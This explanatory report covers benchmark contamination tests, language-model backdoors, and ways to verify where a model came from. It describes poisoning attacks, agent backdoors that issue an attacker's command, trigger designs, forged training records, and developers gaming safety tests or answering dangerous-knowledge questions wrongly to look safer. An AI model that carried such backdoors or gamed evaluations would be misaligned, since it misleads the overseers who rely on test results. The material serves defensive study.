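| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

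ERNIE even copied a spelling mistake from HumanEval. The evidence that it trained on these questions is very strong, but it fell from first place to last partly because of the scoring. Marking every leaked question wrong also penalises a model for questions it could have solved anyway. In the earlier example, the model would score 40 per cent instead of its true 50. On the OpenBookQA questions with no detected leak, ERNIE answered about 97 per cent correctly (14.2 ÷ 14.6). It may be good at such questions, or the test may have missed some leaks. The original ranking is unreliable, but the adjusted one does not show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

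The test can also give false positives. All four models reproduced 13 to 14 per cent of WinoGrande, but its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model can produce the second from the first.

### A test based on the order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a contamination test with a known rate of false alarms. Public copies of a benchmark normally list the questions in the same order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the benchmark should not systematically assign it a higher probability than a shuffled order, but a model that memorised the file may.

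The tester divides the benchmark into r blocks of neighbouring questions and calculates for each block:

s = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders)

P is the probability the model gives to the whole block of text. Without contamination, s should average zero. The tester combines the blocks into one statistic:

t = mean of s ÷ (standard deviation of s ÷ √r)

A large positive t gives a small p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this strong from a model that never trained on the benchmark. A tester who flags every model with p below 0.05 will wrongly flag about 5 per cent of clean models.

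To find out how often the test misses a leak, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks.

| Copies of the benchmark in the training data | Benchmarks tested | Leaks detected at p < 0.05 | Range of p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0.00000000002 or less |
| 50 or 100 | 4 | 4 | Too small for the computer to distinguish from zero |

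In another experiment, the test began to work reliably at about four copies. The test requires the probabilities a model assigns to text. Anyone with the weights can calculate these, and a few closed services also provide them.

Oren and colleagues then tested five public models on eight benchmarks. On seven of these, one of the 35 p-values was below 0.05, at 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. Chance alone would produce one or two such results among 35, and they describe this one as borderline. The eighth benchmark, MMLU, is a collection of smaller tests, some of which probably do not list their questions in an arbitrary order. They left out the tests they suspected of this and combined the results for the rest, which gave p-values of 0.014 for Llama 2 and 0.011 for Mistral-7B. They treat these as a sign of mild contamination but not as proof, because the guarantee about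 false alarms no longer holds.

The test detects only copied files, so a developer could evade it by shuffling or rewording the questions before training on them.

### Comparing old and new questions

Users of a closed service can compare its scores on an old benchmark with its scores on new questions of the same kind. A large drop suggests that the model had an advantage on the old questions, but the new ones may be harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an earlier study that changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent. Since the drops were similar, they could reflect harder tasks, overfitting by both models or some of each. Testing a model that had certainly never trained on the original tasks would help to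 separate these explanations.

The text a model writes while it works can reveal more about whether it was trained on the test. Terminal-Bench sets computer tasks and grades them with hidden tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned apparent hidden requirements in 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so in 1. In a music task, it listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, though it could have learned the usual ranges of a choir from textbooks. The earlier work that the paper replicated provides stronger evidence, because a model there kept following a hidden rule after researchers had edited the task to contradict it.

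### Qwen2.5 and the random rewards

In 2025, a leaked benchmark cast doubt on a series of findings about reinforcement learning. Researchers had trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, and its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 29.1 points. When they gave out the rewards at random, the score still rose by 21.4 points, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Llama and OLMo models improved little or became worse.

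Wu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen model had memorised the MATH-500 benchmark. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, the model completed the rest exactly in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6 per cent. The figures for Llama 3.1 were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a newer mathematics benchmark, neither model completed any problems. The researchers then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards led to steady improvement.

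They blame a limit on how far each round of training can change the model. The limit applies once a token's probability has risen by a fifth. A token with a probability of 50 per cent reaches it at 60 per cent, but a token at 85 per cent would have to reach 102 per cent, which is impossible. Random rewards can therefore keep strengthening answers that were already likely, including memorised ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. It found that training Qwen with false rewards made the correct MATH-500 answers more predictable to the model and the text as a whole less predictable. It did not find this in Llama or OLMo.

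Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculated that the limit has too small an effect to teach a model anything, and found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models as well. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that the wording of the prompt brings out an ability the model already has and some random updates happen to strengthen it.

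The completion test is good evidence that MATH-500 leaked into Qwen's training data. It is less certain that the leak caused the gains from random rewards, because the new arithmetic problems also differed from MATH-500 in other ways, such as having long decimal answers, and so do not isolate the effect of memory. Either way, a training method that appears to work only on Qwen and only on old benchmarks may have taught the model nothing, so Wu and colleagues recommend testing several model families on uncontaminated questions.

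### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that human engineers had checked. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and leaked solutions.

OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks, mostly in the tests that grade the answers. Some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that was missing from the task description. Others checked for features that were not in the description. The faulty tasks make up about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, but the other 362 tasks may contain more faults. Training on the benchmark did not cause these faults, and most of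 them lower scores.

OpenAI looked for leaks by using GPT-5 to question three other models about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced details of the original programmers' changes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task and its solution when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had trained on at least some of the tasks. It did not publish the share of tasks that leaked or estimate how many points the leaks added to scores, so nobody can use the audit to correct a model's score.

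The two problems interact, because a model that has memorized the original solution can pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model mentioned in its reasoning a setting that the hidden tests required but the task did not specify, and linked it to a later version of the software. It could have learned this from public release notes, which are legitimate training material for a programming model.

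OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder leaks. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 per cent of the tasks were faulty, which shows that a benchmark with few leaks can still be a poor measure.

### Why leaked tests are a security problem

Developers use test results to decide whether a model is safe to release, and customers use them to choose one. Anyone who knows the questions in advance can influence both decisions. An attacker who uploads a model to a hub could train it on popular benchmarks so that high scores attract downloads. The same model could contain a backdoor that doesn't affect those scores. A model built on a contaminated base model can also inherit its inflated scores, even if the data used for further training is clean.

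Safety tests can leak as well. Many of them are public lists of harmful requests, and a developer can train a model to refuse exactly those. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request it trained on but only 60 per cent of new ones. If 90 per cent of a public test was in its training data, it will refuse 96 per cent of the requests in that test. A leaked test of dangerous knowledge makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but a dishonest developer could make the model look safer by training it to answer the known questions wrongly. Most of the evidence of leaks comes from tests of ability, so it is unclear how common leaks are in safety tests.

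### What each remedy asks outsiders to trust

A benchmark's owner can keep the questions secret. This works better for open-weight models, because the owner can run them on private computers. Testing a closed model means sending the questions to its provider, who could keep them. Outsiders have to trust the owner not to share the questions with a favoured developer, whichever kind of model is tested. They also have to trust that the questions are sound, because they cannot check them for faults as OpenAI's reviewers did.

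Keeping test questions secret does not stop a developer from submitting many versions of a model and publishing the best result. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* cites researchers who accuse OpenAI, Meta and Google of doing something similar on public sites where users compare chatbots.

Another remedy is to test models on new questions. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add recent ones, so a tester can use only those published after a model's training ended. Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer for that date. The new questions must also be about as difficult as the old ones, or scores from different months will not be comparable. Computer-generated problems avoid the need for dates, but realistic software projects are harder to generate than arithmetic problems.

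Some benchmarks include a marker, a unique string of characters that developers can search for and remove along with the text around it. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for these strings and password-protecting files posted online. Both measures help honest developers avoid training on test questions by accident, but a dishonest developer can open the file and delete the marker, and someone who copies a question to a forum will probably leave the marker out. Oren and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers also shuffle their questions before publication and say they have done so, which would make the test based on question order more reliable.

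Developers can also publish their decontamination code, so that outsiders can see which benchmarks were checked and what counted as a match. With the code alone, outsiders have to trust that the developer ran it on all the training data. Zingg and colleagues note that open data allows outsiders to search for benchmark questions. The ZebraLogic case shows why the data matters as well as the code, because Ai2 had published its method and the puzzles still ended up in the training data.

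## Looking for backdoors in data, weights and behaviour

Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor because they measure how a model behaves without the trigger. After pretraining, the largest models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model. Once fully trained as agents, the poisoned models wrote exactly the right command for 11.5 per cent of test requests, compared with 11.9 per cent for the clean model. Without the rare trigger string, the poisoned models almost never issued the attacker's command.

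Trying every possible trigger is infeasible. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10²⁵ different five-token sequences. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 300 billion years.

The trigger may not be a fixed sequence. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to particular speakers, cites earlier work in which fine-tuning the model set off the backdoor or the attacker split the trigger across a conversation. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds three kinds of trigger: dates, combinations of ordinary words and the set of tools an agent can use. A model that passes every test in a chat window may therefore still have a backdoor that activates only when the model runs as an agent.

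### Searching the training data

If the training data is available, a defender can search it for poison. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes defences that remove suspicious examples before training and others that limit their effect during it. Tran and colleagues published a well-known method in 2018 that looks for anomalies in a model's internal signals. Poisoned examples often share a pattern that clean examples lack, so the method finds the direction in which the signals vary most and discards the examples furthest along it. They designed it for models that sort inputs into labelled classes, where poison can make up a noticeable share of one class. A web corpus has no such classes, and the poison may be a millionth of the text.

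A filter for pretraining data needs very high recall, the share of poisoned documents it removes. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor and 100 were not. If an attacker had planted 1,000, a filter would have to remove 900 of them to reach 100. The agent backdoor needed more poisoned documents, but its effect faded slowly as their number fell. Removing 99.5 per cent of its roughly 500,000 documents would leave 2,500, and a model trained with that number still occasionally issued the attacker's command.

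Wrongly removing some harmless text is less of a problem, since developers already throw away most of what they collect. They could set a filter to discard anything slightly suspicious. This works poorly against the poison that Hu and colleagues wrote, which looks like ordinary manuals and software notes. A filter strict enough to catch nearly all of it might also remove much of the text from which a model learns to use computers.

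Searching is easier once somebody has seen what the backdoor does. If an agent downloads a program from a strange address, an investigator can search the training data for that address. OLMoTrace, a tool Ai2 released in 2025, finds passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word.

Word searches would miss the *Winter Soldier* poison, which contains neither the trigger nor the response. Investigators can also calculate how training on each document would change the weights, and compare this with the change that would make the bad output more likely. This might find the *Winter Soldier* texts, since their makers chose them to produce a similar change. But the calculation takes about as much computing power as another pass through the corpus, unless the investigators can first narrow the search. It also requires an example of the bad behaviour and access to the data,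 so it is more useful for investigating an attack than for preventing one.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Most people who download an open-weight model have only the weights. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner developed at Microsoft for this situation. It relies on the tendency of a backdoored model to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.

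The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. A model that has memorised its fine-tuning data often writes out some of it. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its next token, to get varied text.

It then looks for short strings of characters that recur in this text. It groups similar outputs, keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. The strings from the largest group become the candidates.

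In the third step, the scanner puts pieces of these strings, each two, five or ten tokens long, in front of a few ordinary requests. It gives each piece x a score:

score(x) = average over requests of [γA + δH + ζD]

A measures attention, which is how strongly each token affects the model's processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the words of the request are only weakly connected to the trigger, so A is low. H measures the randomness of the answer, which falls when the trigger forces a particular response. D is based on the probability of the model's normal answer, which also falls. γ, δ and ζ set how much each measure counts towards the score. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

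Finally, the scanner checks whether any of these ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For a backdoor with a fixed response, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, with and without the candidate, and reports a backdoor if the candidate makes the answers much more alike. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, it reports a backdoor if the candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security holes.

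Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Backdoor | Base model | Backdoored copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed response | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
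| Fixed response | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed response | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed response (88 per cent) and five of the six that produced insecure code. In three of the missed cases, it mistook part of the memorised response for the trigger. In the other three, the trigger was not among the candidates.

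It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, there would be about a one in 18 chance of that result even if the true false-alarm rate were 20 per cent. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about studying biology made its answers unusually similar.

The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of it was often enough to activate the backdoor. In the small Gemma model, a single token worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which the scanner would then have to find.

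### Where the scanner is likely to fail

These tests favoured the scanner in several ways. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorise the trigger. The scanner might find much less in a model trained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of ordinary ones. The team also used different values of γ and δ, and a different final check, for each of the two kinds of backdoor. A real defender would not know which kind to expect, although they could run both versions.

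Fixed phrases are also the easiest triggers to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responded instead to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The paper did not test the full scanner, which varies its settings and then searches for patterns, but those later steps still need text related to the backdoor.

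Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner may miss some types of backdoor, including secret triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. The scanner also needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model.

### Internal signals and clean copies

Some defenders look for a backdoor in the signals inside a model rather than trying to make it reveal its trigger. One tool for this is a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in those signals. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with about 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Certain internal features distinguished prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Suppressing such a feature did not necessarily stop the switch, but suppressing other features further along the path from trigger to response could.

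The researchers knew the triggers in advance. A defender who does not know the trigger has no examples to learn the pattern from, and a probe that detects one backdoor may miss another.

Sometimes the defender knows what the bad behaviour would be but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, from the behaviour. They changed the model's internal signals until it produced the bad behaviour, then compared the changes with known concepts to see which they resembled. This worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic tests. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model with reinforcement learning to state its own trigger. Even if this works, a defender would have to test each stated trigger, because a model can also produce plausible but false ones.

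A defender who has a copy of the clean base model can also study only what changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes two test models for this approach. The first repeats a hostile sentence when the trigger is present. The second answers the question normally but inserts a fact about whales after its first sentence. The whale backdoor is closer to what a careful attacker might use for propaganda, because most of each answer looks normal.

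Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base can narrow the search for a backdoor, but every fine-tuned model also has legitimate differences from its base. The comparison also requires a clean base. If the poison entered during pretraining, both models contain the same backdoor, and subtracting one from the other will hide it.

### Red teams and audits

Red-teamers are people who try to make a model misbehave before an attacker does. Random requests are a poor way for them to find a backdoor. If one request in a million contains the trigger, the chance of finding it in n random requests is:

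1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

With 10,000 requests, the chance of triggering the backdoor is about 1 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take about three million requests, and the testers would still have to recognise the bad answer. They can improve their odds by concentrating on likely triggers, such as dates, company names and sensitive subjects.

A developer who finds a trigger may still be unable to remove the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, training a model to behave well on prompts meant to expose its backdoor made the backdoor harder to detect.

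In a contest run by the trading firm Jane Street, competitors had to find backdoors in three altered copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon reports that competitors received the complete weights, a service for reading the models' internal signals and a smaller model for practice. Automatically sending the models a wide range of requests did not work. This is one competitor's account, but the competitors knew that every model had a backdoor, which an ordinary user would not know.

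How much an audit finds may depend on what the auditors can examine. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The experiment involved only one model, and the hidden objective was not a backdoor with a trigger. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result does not show which mattered more.

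### Nine true alarms and a thousand false ones

A scanner that works well on a test set can still be hard to use on a model hub. Suppose a hub has 100,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors. The scanner detects 90 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models:

true alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one in 100 flagged models has a backdoor. If the hub removed every flagged model, it would take down about 1,000 clean models along with nine backdoored ones, and it would still miss one backdoored model. Hugging Face has more than three million public models, so the same scanner would wrongly flag about 30,000 of them.

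For half of the alarms to be true, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 11,000. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 13 clean models, whereas demonstrating a rate that low would require testing roughly 33,000 without a false alarm.

A second scan could reduce the number of false alarms. If another scanner had the same error rates and made unrelated mistakes, about eight true alarms and ten false ones would remain. But scanners that look for similar signs often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

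Microsoft's scanner reports a suspected trigger with each alarm, so a reviewer can add the trigger to new requests and see whether the model misbehaves. A large company could check 1,000 alarms this way. A scanner that gave only a suspicion score would leave the reviewer with little to test.

The share of models with backdoors is a guess, since nobody knows the true figure. If attackers had corrupted 1,000 of the 100,000 models, the same scanner would raise 900 true alarms and about 990 false ones. Scanning the most popular models first would also make sense, because a backdoor in one of them could affect far more people.

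### Backdoors that cannot be detected

Better scanners would not catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly build in a way to get any application approved with a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

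One of their methods, which works on any such model, adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless small details of the input form a valid signature. Someone who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor. This guarantee does not cover a defender who can read the weights.

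A stronger result does cover that defender, but only for certain simple models. Training these models begins with random numbers. The attacker uses the correct data and training procedure, but chooses starting numbers that only look random. Even with the weights, the training data and the starting numbers, no efficient program can distinguish the result from a clean model unless it can also solve a problem that researchers believe is beyond any practical computer.

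The proof therefore depends on unproven but widely accepted assumptions about these problems, and it also assumes that the attacker controls the randomness used in training. It concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and the stronger version applies only to two simple designs. It does not show that any existing language model has such a backdoor, but it does rule out a scanner guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model.

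An attacker who can only poison the training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the model has to learn to recognise the trigger from the poisoned examples. A defender with the same number of examples, correctly labelled by whether they contain the trigger, can therefore train a detector in the same way. A rule too hard for the defender to learn like this would also be too hard for the attacker's model.

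Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When a secret position in the input determined whether the backdoor activated, the defender's reconstruction became more successful as the attack did. With a cryptographically hard rule, neither did better than chance.

This result is reassuring mainly after an attack has been discovered, because the defender needs examples that contain the trigger, and finding those is usually the hardest part. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 design by Draguns and colleagues that hides a secret in a model this way. Nor does the proof cover poison that the attacker optimises to carry hidden information, so it may not apply to the *Winter Soldier* method.

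### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A user who can stop a backdoor from working may not need to find it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and combining the model's answers to several noisy versions. This can destroy a trigger that depends on tiny changes to the input. But the user has to know roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can make the trigger strong enough to survive it. Enough noise to stop every trigger might also make the model useless. Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their backdoors based on digital signatures can survive it.

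A method with stronger guarantees is available for some tasks. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use the structure of the correct answers to avoid giving the model the suspicious input. A simple calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose a model should multiply a number by 7 and give the last three digits of the result, but an attacker has made it give wrong answers for ten secret numbers out of 1,000. To find the answer for x, the user picks a random number r and calculates:

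answer for x = (answer for x + r) − (answer for r)

The user keeps only the last three digits at each step. If x is 123 and r is 650, the model gives 411 for x + r, which is 773, and 550 for r. Subtracting gives −139, and adding 1,000 gives 861, the correct value of 7 × 123. The model receives only random numbers, so the attacker cannot choose an input that reaches the backdoor. The chance that either number is one of the ten bad ones is at most 2 per cent, and the user can make a wrong answer less likely by repeating the process and taking the most common result.

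This method works without access to the weights and without knowing whether there is a backdoor, but it needs a precise relationship between the correct answers to different inputs. There is no comparable rule for combining answers to random requests into a good essay or computer program. A user could reword each request before giving it to a language model, which might break a trigger that depends on exact wording but would not stop one that depends on the subject.

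### DeepSeek's code and the problem of intent

Finding suspicious behaviour in a model does not show who caused it or whether it was deliberate. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, even though they were irrelevant to the programming task. Without such a mention, 19 per cent of its answers had serious security flaws, compared with 27.2 per cent when the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

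CrowdStrike ran the published weights on its own computers, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not have caused the difference. It also found that the model often refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, even after planning an answer in its reasoning.

This resembles a backdoor because an apparently irrelevant phrase harmfully changes the model's behaviour. But the effect was much weaker than in most laboratory backdoors, which work nearly every time. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have taught it to associate these subjects with something bad, and that this association had accidentally affected its code. The company did not claim that DeepSeek had planted a backdoor.

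The effect's small size does not rule out intent, because an attacker who wanted to avoid blame might choose a weak effect. The model could also have learned the association from web text without anybody at DeepSeek knowing. Repeating CrowdStrike's tests could confirm the pattern but not identify its cause, because any of these causes would produce insecure code. Investigators would need the training data, the post-training instructions and perhaps the company's internal messages, none of which DeepSeek has published for R1.

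Matsuoka proposes a scale of evidence that runs from backdoors researchers build themselves, through troubling behaviour in a released model, to a confirmed malicious model or a real attack. CrowdStrike's finding fits the middle category because the behaviour is real but malicious intent is unproven. Matsuoka also warns against treating a model's country of origin as evidence of a backdoor, since somebody who fine-tunes, compresses or redistributes a model can also add one.

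Even a clear backdoor in published training data might not show who planted it. Zingg and colleagues note that the developer could have collected text that someone else had already poisoned. Evidence that the developer added the poison by hand, or changed the weights after training, would be much stronger, but it would have to come from records of how the model was made.

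## Proving which data and code produced the weights

Hashes and signatures can show that a downloaded model is the file that the developer published. But for large models, nobody yet has a practical way to prove which data and code produced the weights, so users have to trust the developer's description of them.

### Checking that a file is genuine

To sign a model, the developer first calculates a hash of every file in the release, including the settings and the chat template as well as the weights. The developer lists these hashes in one document and calculates a hash of that document, h. A signing program then combines h with a private key, a secret number that only the developer holds:

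signature = Sign(private key, h)

The developer publishes the signature and a matching public key. The user recalculates h from the downloaded files and runs a check:

Verify(public key, h, signature) → valid or invalid

If anyone has changed even one weight, h will be different and the check will fail.

A hash without a signature offers less protection, because an attacker who takes over the download page can replace both the file and the hash. The attacker cannot forge the developer's signature without the developer's private key, but can sign a fake model with a different key, and the signature will be valid for that key. The user therefore has to get the developer's public key from somewhere the attacker does not control.

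Sigstore, a free signing service for software, spares developers from guarding a private key for years. The developer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the account to a signing key. A public log records each signature, so a company can notice if someone else signs a model in its name. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs models this way or with ordinary keys. Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue the same year. Hugging Face shows a hash for each large file but leaves signing to the uploader.

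In October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia advised companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming where a model came from before testing what it does. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports their reasoning that tests show how a file behaves but not which file it is. Checking provenance first makes sense because a tampered copy can pass every test that lacks the trigger but will fail a check against the original developer's signature. Microsoft and Nvidia also advise companies to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk.

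A valid signature shows only that somebody with the private key signed these exact files. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages will sign the poisoned model. An insider can alter the weights before the company signs them, and anyone who steals the key can sign anything. People who compress or fine-tune a model have to sign their own versions, and their users have to trust them as well as the original developer.

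### Why retraining is not a check

Open-source programmers can use reproducible builds to prove which source code produced a program. A compiler turns the source code people read into the program computers run. Anyone can repeat this step in a controlled environment and compare the result with the published program bit by bit. If the two match, the program came from that code.

Zingg and colleagues explain that large language models have no equivalent. One obstacle is the hardware and time needed to check a result by retraining. Hall's (2026) *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* describes an openly documented training run for a model with 535 billion weights, which uses 23 billion of them for each token. The team planned to train it on 18 trillion tokens for about three months, and an outsider would need similar hardware for a similar time to repeat the run.

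Even then, the new weights would almost certainly differ from the published ones, because computers round the results of their calculations. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010

On the first line, each 4 disappears in rounding. On the second, the two 4s together are large enough to change the rounded result. Real computers keep more digits, but training involves very long sums, and each type of processor splits them up and adds the parts in its own order. A tiny difference in one step changes the starting point for the next, so the two runs diverge over tens of thousands of steps.

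*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other reasons why results differ between hardware setups. Some processors round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero. The same random seed, the number that starts a random sequence, produces different sequences on different hardware. Changing the number of processors can also change the order in which the model receives its data. The "deterministic" setting in common training software makes results repeatable only on the same machine.

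An outsider who retrains a model to check its published weights may have to accept a near match, because two untampered runs may differ slightly in almost every weight. A tolerance loose enough to allow for this could also accept a backdoored model, since the BadEngram backdoor in Qwen changed only 0.019 per cent of the weights.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 as a check that requires less computation than full retraining. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and records the settings and data used between them. A verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved ones. Jia and colleagues demonstrated the method on small image classifiers.

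When a verifier repeats part of the training, rounding can make the result differ slightly from the recorded checkpoint. The verifier has to tolerate this difference, and a forger can exploit that. To invent a training history for weights from an undisclosed process, the forger draws a path from random starting weights to the real weights and places fake checkpoints along it, with settings that make each training step tiny. If the path has a length of 100 and the verifier tolerates a difference of 0.1, a few thousand checkpoints would leave every gap well within the tolerance. A verifier who repeated any stretch would end up close to the next checkpoint, although the training never happened. Zingg and colleagues cite 2023 research that found proof-of-learning too fragile to rely on.

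A related method tests checkpoints for statistical traces of the training data, since a model briefly predicts a text better just after training on it. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that the method can confirm that the model trained on the declared data but is poor at detecting undeclared data. It could therefore miss a few hundred poisoned documents.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

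A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here the statement would be that training on data with a certain hash, under certain rules, turned one set of weights into another. The trainer's software translates the calculations into equations and produces a proof that the equations all hold. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the training or reading the data. The checker has to trust the cryptography and the software that wrote the equations, but not the trainer.

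Producing the proof is very slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second for each update of a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 1.61 billion would need up to 161 seconds per update, or about five months for 81,000 updates. The actual time would probably be much longer, because developers of language models process millions of tokens in each update. Zingg and colleagues consider the method too expensive to be practical. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang disagree in their June 2026 paper, *Zero Knowledge Verification for Frontier AI Training Is Possible*.

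Proofs of training take less computation when they cover less of the process. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to fine-tuning, which involves far fewer steps than pretraining. For each run, the trainer publishes the proof and hashes of the dataset, the starting weights, the rules and the final weights. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a narrower proof that links a model to an approved dataset but does not cover the training process. A hospital could use it to show that a model is tied to authorised records, but it would not rule out a mistake or a deliberate change in the training.

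### Training that anyone can repeat exactly

Verifiable training removes the rounding differences between devices, so a verifier can demand an exact match. The company Gensyn did this for OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights that it pretrained on 400 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues wrote a library of mathematical operations that add numbers in the same order and round them the same way on every supported device. They also kept the order of the data the same regardless of the number of processors.

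Gensyn published the data, the training code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. An auditor can repeat a step on an ordinary computer, which does the work of all 48 original processors one after another, and compare the hash of the result with the published one. Gensyn had to restart the run several times during training, and used the hashes to confirm that the repeated steps matched the earlier ones.

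No single auditor is likely to check the whole run. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 processors, or about 22 minutes on one. The complete run would take one such processor more than three and a half years, and a home computer much longer. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check different steps. This works only if they cover enough of the 80,957 steps and report honestly.

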